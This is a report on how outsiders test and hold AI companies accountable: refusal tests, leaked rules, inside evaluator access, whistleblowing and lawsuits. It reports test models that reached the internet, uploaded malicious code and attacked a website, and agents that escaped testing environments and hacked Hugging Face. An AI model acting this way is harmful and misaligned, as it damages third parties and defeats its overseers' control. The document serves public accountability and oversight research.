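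The institute published the material it gave the experts, so readers who distrust the panel can examine it themselves. But each expert's grades for each company are confidential, and the experts could weight the indicators however they liked. Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with reasons and sources, so a company that thinks it deserved a point can find the decision and contest it.

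## What can be learned only by testing the product or from inside?

Outsiders can't tell from a published document how a product behaves, or what a company does about customers who break its rules. Anyone with an account can test some of this. The rest is in company records, which outsiders can see only if the company grants access or someone leaks them.

| What a reader might take from a usage policy | Who can check it |
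|---|---|
| The product refuses requests that the policy bans | Anyone with an account |
| The company finds and stops customers who break the rules | Staff, and evaluators with inside access; a suspended customer sees only one case |
| The company is as careful with its own use of its models | Staff, and evaluators with inside access |
| Government customers follow the same rules as everyone else | The customer and sometimes the company |

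Companies seldom make even the first claim outright, so a tester who gets a banned answer has usually found a weak safeguard rather than a broken commitment.

### Counting Grok's images

In the last days of 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs that others had posted. Grok published many of the results as replies. Some showed children, which clearly broke xAI's usage policy. The rules on adults were less clear, and Davidson and colleagues found no term specifically on intimate images of adults made without consent. Press reports quoted a ban on depicting people "in a pornographic manner", but xAI could have argued that an image of someone in a bikini isn't pornographic.

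Because the replies were public, outsiders could count them, which they can almost never do with a chatbot. Davidson and colleagues cite an early figure from the magazine WIRED of at least 20,000 images since 25 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, reached a far higher number in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*. From a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days, it estimated that 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. The group did not analyse the prompts, so it couldn't say how many of the people shown had consented.

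X restricted the feature in January, and Reuters tested the restrictions in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined nearly identical requests. xAI sent its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and did not address the findings.

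The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but in samples this small, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds. The comparison with rival products is more informative because it suggests that xAI could have blocked these requests.

### Wrong answers about voting

Testers can also check whether a chatbot gets facts right. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test in which seven chatbots answered practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

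Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the interface for software developers instead of the ordinary website. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the website. Anyone who tests a chatbot automatically is likely to meet Anthropic's objection, because the developer interface makes it easy to ask thousands of questions but may not behave like the product most people use. Testers can respond with fairly little work by repeating a sample of the questions on the website, as the nonprofit did.

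None of these errors necessarily broke a usage policy. When a voter asks where to vote and gets the wrong address, neither the voter nor the company has broken a rule, unless the company promised accuracy elsewhere. The test found errors that matter to voters and that comparing policy documents could not have revealed, but it is poor evidence of whether anyone kept a commitment.

### Users as auditors

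Much testing starts by accident. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied how ordinary users discover harmful behaviour in software during everyday use. In one of their cases, hotel guests worked out that the lowest score they could give on Booking.com was 2.5 out of 10, which raised the ratings of bad hotels. In another, a user noticed in 2020 that Twitter's automatic cropping had kept a white face in a picture and cut out a Black one. Thousands of people then posted their own test images.

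The process typically began when someone noticed a problem and others spread the word. People then proposed explanations and tested them together, and finally somebody worked on a remedy. Users can find problems that professional auditors miss because they know their own languages and circumstances, and because some failures appear only in everyday use. According to Davidson and colleagues, users in the Grok case seem to have raised the alarm before xAI's internal checks did.

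Users are better at finding a problem than at measuring it. People post the striking examples and discard the dull ones, so a reader of the Twitter thread might have thought the cropping nearly always favoured white faces. Measuring the bias took a controlled test, in which Twitter's own researchers later found a difference of 4% from equal treatment.

### What a refusal test leaves open

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a few refusals prove little. If a tester tries 300 phishing requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because the 95% upper limit after *n* tries with no failures is roughly 3/*n*. At a million such requests a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 phishing emails.

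Companies also change their models and filters often, sometimes without changing the product name. A company can block the exact prompts in a news report within hours, so anyone who repeats them the next day may not see the problem. A careful tester therefore records the date, the full exchange, and the model version where the company shows it. Keeping some prompts unpublished also helps, because a later test can then show whether the company fixed the general problem or only the published examples.

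The biggest gap in outside testing is the *base rate*, meaning how often people make harmful requests. Suppose one company's model complies with 10% of phishing requests and receives 1,000 a day, while another's complies with 1% and receives 100,000. The first model would look ten times worse on a refusal test, though the second writes ten times as many phishing emails. These figures also leave out the accounts that each company later suspends.

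Outsiders rarely know how many requests of a given kind a company receives. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use. Researchers can use companies' published analyses, which often answer the companies' own questions, or public datasets, which lean towards casual use. In a pilot earlier in 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the combined results without the company's direction. The same method could estimate how often people ask Claude for phishing emails and how often it writes them. Researchers would still have to trust Anthropic to collect the data properly, and Anthropic would decide who could take part.

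### Rules against testing

Testing whether a safeguard works often means asking the product for something the safeguard should block. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of five providers and found that all five banned abusing the platform, which commonly included getting around its safeguards. They concluded that the terms forbade studies of how easily people can breach those safeguards, even studies meant to warn the public.

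Other terms restrict research that isn't about the companies. OpenAI required its review and approval for uses in national security or intelligence, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting approval. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which is a problem for researchers who study loneliness or political feeling. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants in experiments, with an ethics committee's approval, but it was unclear whether they could use Claude to do so.

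A researcher who breaks a product's terms of service risks losing the account needed for the work. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had banned him after he tested whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened two more accounts to continue, and Midjourney banned those too.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. It has two parts:

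- Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws.
- Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that work.

The second promise is harder to design, because a fraudster can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. The legal promise carries less risk, since a company could still sue anyone who acted in bad faith.

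Davidson and colleagues propose a slightly different measure, a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms. It would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under suitable ethical oversight, much as academic licences do for commercial software. An addendum gives researchers clearer permission, whereas a safe harbour limits the consequences if they break the terms. Either might work well for university researchers, but a journalist or an ordinary user has no ethics committee, so an addendum might have excluded the Reuters reporters who tested Grok.

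### The rules that Meta never published

Sometimes the rule that explains a product's behaviour is secret. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the testing "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Readers could not tell from the test results alone whether the reporters had found a rare malfunction or a product working as designed.

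Reuters answered part of that question four months later. In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info* (2025), Jeff Horwitz described a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it when building and training the chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe sexual acts to a child in role-play. They also allowed some statements demeaning people for their race, and false claims about public figures if the chatbot added that the claims were untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

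Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were wrong and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Other passages Reuters had questioned remained, and Meta declined to provide the revised document.

These standards governed what the chatbot itself could say, so nobody could have found the problem by reading the usage policy more closely. More testing would have produced more examples but would not have shown that senior staff had approved the rule. Since Meta kept the new version private, outsiders could confirm the correction only by testing the chatbot again.

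### What companies do with their own models

Companies use their most advanced models themselves before anyone else can, and sometimes never release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines this *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Outsiders can't test such a model, and it may have fewer safeguards than a released one. The report acknowledges a significant lack of information about how companies deploy models internally. The summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires go to the state, not to the public.

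Anthropic's search of its own records shows the kind of incident outsiders can miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company found that four of its models had reached the open internet during safety tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected the models to real systems. The models lacked the usual safeguards against cyberattacks because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. One uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

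The company that owned the website might have detected an attack, but it would have had little chance of tracing it to a misconfigured test. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. The public knows about the incidents because Anthropic searched for them and published what it found. Outsiders can't tell whether another company with the same problem has looked.

Decisions about customers are hidden in much the same way, since nobody outside sees the accounts that a company flagged and left open.

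### What may a military customer do?

Anthropic doesn't publish the special terms it agrees with some government customers. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not confirm or deny the report, and said only that every use had to comply with its policies. Without the contract, outsiders could not tell whether the reported use was a breach, a permitted exception or neither.

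Outsiders learned more later that month because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out these limits in a public statement and said the company's defence contracts had never included either use. The Pentagon refused the limits and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors.

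In a court filing from the litigation that followed, reported in WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Anthropic said it could not switch off or alter Claude once it was running on the military's own systems, and could not see what military users typed. If so, Anthropic could set rules for the Pentagon, but neither it nor an evaluator with full access to its offices could directly check whether anyone followed them.

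In September 2026 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found the other designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Whatever the final outcome, the appeals ruling gives other suppliers a reason to be careful about keeping the control they would need to enforce a policy against the military.

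OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the first designation and published selected clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clauses allow use for "all lawful purposes". After criticism, OpenAI added a clause saying that the military shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The public therefore knows more about the wording of this contract than about that of most military software contracts. But a rule that depends on intention is hard to check even with access to the records, and these records are classified. If companies published a list of exceptions, the public would learn which rules the military is exempt from, but not whether it follows the others.

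### Staff who speak up

Employees could fill some of these gaps, as they often do in cases of corporate fraud. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those agreements. A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal.

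Under SB 53, a large developer must now follow its own safety framework, so breaking it is illegal and an employee can report it as such. The law also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. A company may not punish an employee for making these reports or use a contract to prevent them, and an employee who wins in court can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

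The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on general employment law. It also covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, so it would not have protected whoever leaked Meta's chatbot standards.

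The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can also protect people who go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent.

Usage policies fall largely outside both systems. Suppose a moderator at an AI company learns that managers have told the team to ignore fraud by a large customer. That breaks no safety framework and is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might protect the moderator if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law, for example by deceiving consumers about its safeguards. But the moderator would have to make that legal judgement before reporting anything.

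### Letting evaluators in

Companies can also give outsiders access to internal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would see the information and share their conclusions.

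Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and internal tools much like those of the company's own risk teams, according to Сизов's report for a Ukrainian technology site, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic gave up any right to block them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into the categories.

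The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The published report includes a table describing the kinds of important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

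Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

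Anthropic's safety framework uses a doubling as a danger threshold, so even the trivial difference between measuring 1.97 and 2 can matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders comparing published documents could not have reached that view, because the doubt appeared only in the private version.

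Evaluators given inside access at OpenAI also found gaps in how it monitored its own AI agents, METR reported in October 2026. But METR's published work up to early November consists mostly of risk assessments, tests of models and tests of internal monitoring. None of it examines whether a company enforces its usage policy against customers. Amodei's original commitment was to evaluators who verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is broad enough to include such enforcement, so the omission may reflect METR's priorities more than any limit on its access.

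Critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the detailed terms were public, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. METR's right to publish without approval answers part of the objection, and METR used it to disagree with Anthropic within three weeks of the announcement. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR's role, unlike that of the bank supervisors Anthropic cites as its model, isn't required by law.

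Anthropic is free to refuse outsiders access, and has done so. In September it declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). In November the House of Commons committee on business and science asked for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the report but did not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

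## Does exposure change what companies do?

Monitors hope that exposing a broken promise will make a company behave better. This is hard to test for AI companies, because nobody knows what they would have done without the exposure. Economists studying roads and clinics in poorer countries assigned extra monitoring to some places at random and measured the difference. Their experiments did not involve usage policies or safety frameworks, but they provide the best causal evidence on whether scrutiny works.

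### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared official audits with public scrutiny in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government money. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would check their project. In the others, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

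Separately, Olken had hundreds of invitations sent out in randomly chosen villages for the meetings where officials account for the money. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used these to estimate what each road had cost to build. The missing money was the difference between that estimate and the cost officials had reported.

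Audits reduced the share of the road's cost that went missing from about 28% to 19%. Olken's estimates of the reduction range from five to nine percentage points depending on the method, and he settles on about eight.

Public participation did much less. The invitations raised attendance at each meeting by about 15 people, or roughly 40%, but the missing share fell by only 1.5 to 3 points, which could be chance. In villages that received only invitations, missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, while missing materials, a much larger part of the cost, did not fall. Villagers seem to have known at least as much about the missing materials as about the wages, so the difference was probably one of motive. A worker who exposed stolen wages might get the money back, whereas the whole village would share the benefit of a better road.

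The comment forms reduced theft by 5 to 9 points when schools distributed them, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads favoured people who already approved of the project.

Prosecutions after the audits were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings, and the audits had the most effect where the village head would soon face re-election. Because the experiment tested inside access and public exposure together, it can't show how much each contributed.

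Even when villages were certain to be audited, about a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly faulty procedures, such as missing receipts, that didn't prove theft. Officials may also have shifted to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Across all households surveyed, an average of 30% got such work.

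For AI companies, the nearest equivalent to these audits is an evaluator with inside access and the right to publish, as METR has at Anthropic. Users are more like the villagers. They have a strong reason to complain when a company wrongly suspends their accounts, but few people have a personal stake in whether it catches fraudsters who target strangers.

### Report cards for clinics

Public monitoring at first looked much more promising in a Ugandan experiment. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 rural health clinics. In half of the communities, residents received a report card on their clinic's performance and met with staff to agree on improvements, which residents would then monitor. After a year, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in these communities than in the others, and their clinics had about 20% more outpatient visits.

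A much larger trial did not reproduce those results. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), Raffler, Posner and Parkerson tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan clinics. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but child deaths and clinic visits did not change, and residents did not put more pressure on staff. The larger trial deserves more weight, though Ugandan healthcare had improved between the two experiments, which may have left less for monitoring to fix.

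Giving residents information seems to have mattered in the original programme. In a further experiment, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) held the meetings without giving residents data on their clinic's performance, and found no effect on care or health (*Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*). People who want to monitor how an AI company enforces its usage policy are in a similar position, because they can read the policy but can't see the results of enforcement.

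### Grades in restaurant windows

Disclosure can also work through customers, who may leave a company that looks bad. In January 1998, after a television station's hidden cameras showed filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to hygiene. They also estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

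The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same apparent effect in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading. The evidence that customers noticed the grades still stands, but the main reason to think the grades made anyone healthier does not.

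Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) used the restaurant grades as a leading example in *Full Disclosure*, their study of when disclosure rules work. They argued that these rules work only if people can use the information in a decision they already make and the company then notices that their decisions have changed. A grade in the window meets the first condition very well, because people see it as they choose where to eat.

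Safety frameworks are relevant to few such decisions. Someone signing up for a chatbot would have to go looking for its developer's grade from the Future of Life Institute. Large business customers are better placed to use such information, since many already compare suppliers formally before they buy. They also have good reason to read a usage policy, but mainly to find out what they may build. They care much less about whether the developer enforces it against other customers.

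### What AI companies did next

The evidence on AI companies consists of before-and-after accounts with no comparison group, but it does show a pattern in what the companies were willing to change.

| What outsiders exposed | The company's response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | Said it would not enforce them | Staff still depended on other legal protection |
| White House commitments missing from Anthropic's website (2025) | Said it still honoured them, and now has a page on them | Outsiders cannot check all of them |
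| Meta's chatbot rules on children (2025) | Removed the passages | Meta kept the revised rules private |
| Grok's sexualised images (2026) | X restricted the feature | Grok still complied with most of Reuters' test requests |
| Loose surveillance wording in OpenAI's Pentagon contract (2026) | Added a clause | The clause covers only intentional surveillance |
| Four alleged breaches of safety frameworks (2025–2026) | Denied all four | OpenAI promised to clarify one rule |

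Companies often acted quickly when they could answer criticism by deleting a passage or adding a clause. In the four safety framework cases, no company admitted a breach. They may not have committed any. Another possible reason is that an admission could be expensive now that breaking a framework is illegal in California. But that can't explain xAI's denial, which concerned a model released before the law took effect.

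Exposure has also persuaded some companies to disclose more, such as those that now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. This benefits the public, though a company can answer a survey without changing how it tests its models.

The prospect of legal action may influence companies more than a bad grade does. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies changed their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations. Kentucky had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play human-like characters, in the first state action of its kind. Thirty-five attorneys general had also written to xAI about Grok.

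### Which cases reached the courts

California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 in the eleven months since the law took effect, despite the Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI.

California did act after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

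The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community. Both let the state ask a court to order changes, while SB 53 provides only for fines, which may be one reason Attorney General Rob Bonta chose them. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other laws forbid.

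California accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their testing environment. If the state proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI did not do what it told the public, which no outsider could have discovered by reading a safety framework.

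Much of the evidence came from people with unusual access. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, told OpenAI about it. OpenAI later admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state complains that even under subpoena, OpenAI provided mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes that account of its cooperation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Six weeks earlier, Bonta had said his team was looking closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

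The break-in also seems to have changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August, a month after the incident, the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). None of the Midas Project's earlier findings had led to anything comparable.

### Eight states and a federal inquiry

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or harm others. They also cite the models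 that hacked into other companies.

The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

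There is little sign that public monitors prompted these suits. The week before they were filed, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported that some protections in OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended. But that product launched in August, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. The report could help the states argue that OpenAI's changes were inadequate, but it probably came too late to have prompted the suits.

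Public information did help prompt an earlier step, a letter to OpenAI in August from a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) said that the Hugging Face attack may have broken the law "based on facts already in the public record". The most important of those facts came from the companies involved, not from a monitor. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, the states also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests that had led to the attack.

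A monitor's dated public warning can later help prove that a company had reason to know of a danger, even if the warning doesn't start a case. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The eight states likewise argue that the harms were foreseeable.

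The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. No public evidence shows that a monitor's complaint started the investigation.

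The FTC and the states are relying on old laws against unfair and deceptive conduct, which might also cover a company that falsely told customers it enforced its usage policy. Investigators would need the company's records to prove this, and unlike a monitor, they can demand them.

Such cases can have large consequences. In August Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The case began when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked Meta's internal research. The states started investigating Instagram soon afterward, in 2021, and reached the settlement almost five years later.

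### Promising less where the promise binds

Scrutiny can also lead companies to make weaker promises, because SB 53's fines make a precise commitment riskier than a vague one.

Gallagher accuses Anthropic of responding to this incentive. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document much thinner and says it defines levels of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. Gallagher also says it was designed to be easy to comply with, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

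Anthropic gives a different reason for having two documents. It wants its voluntary policy to describe best practice even where that exceeds or differs from the law. The two documents also cover different risks. The compliance framework addresses cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds. The voluntary policy, however, has a threshold for AI that automates research.

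A separate document is therefore reasonable when the rules cover different ground. But that difference doesn't explain why the binding document should contain weaker commitments on the risks that appear in both. For example, Anthropic could have put its firmest commitments on biological weapons in the document that California can enforce.

The fine is too small to be the main concern. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about 26 minutes. A finding that Anthropic had broken the law could do far more damage through harm to its reputation, lost government contracts and private lawsuits. Companies may therefore word their commitments cautiously to avoid being found in breach, even if the fine does little to make them keep their promises.

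Legal risk is also only a partial explanation, because Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy too when it dropped the pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky defended that change by citing competition and pressure on staff, not the threat of fines.

OpenAI also has two documents, but this has not protected it from criticism. The Midas Project made its September allegation because OpenAI had assessed its new models under the document it does not use for California's law.

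Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards, as in American accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules and the SEC oversees it. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's flexibility as a possible strength because AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know the best rules. An expert board would partly address Ball's concern because it could revise its standards faster than a legislature. But the board would need people who understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies.

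### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

People who expose what companies do can face trouble for it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, according to NBC News. It sent the subpoenas during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns its rival xAI and wanted to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional for-profit company.

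Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home in the evening, and that OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, then still a bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for records of the group's contacts with journalists, politicians and former OpenAI employees about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were working with Musk. He noted that Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit supporting part of Musk's case, and said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly wrote of the subpoenas, "this doesn't seem great".

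OpenAI's explanation is plausible for the questions about funding, since Musk had an obvious interest in supporting its critics. It is less plausible for the demand for Encode's messages about SB 53, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, not California's bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers or find free legal help to answer a subpoena, while the cost to OpenAI is trivial.

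Both groups still criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months after the subpoenas, and the Midas Project later made further allegations. The subpoenas may have deterred other people from criticising OpenAI, but those people would have had little reason to say so.

### The monitors' own weaknesses

Monitors make mistakes too. The Midas Project, for example, described Grok 4.1's lying score as an honesty rate. Readers can spot such mistakes because the group explains its reasoning. But a headline about a possible violation reaches more people than a later argument about what a table's columns mean, so a company can suffer for a breach it did not commit.

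Many monitors, including the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, also campaign for stricter limits on AI. This gives them a reason to choose the less charitable reading when a rule is ambiguous, as several of the disputed rules are. Their findings can still be true, and people who weren't worried about AI would have less reason to read 40-page frameworks.

Donors can also create conflicts of interest. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, before he founded xAI, one of the nine companies the institute now grades. Its panel gave xAI an F, so there is no sign of favouritism. OpenAI's questions about its critics' funding were still reasonable to ask in public, and a monitor that lists its donors can answer them without being subpoenaed.

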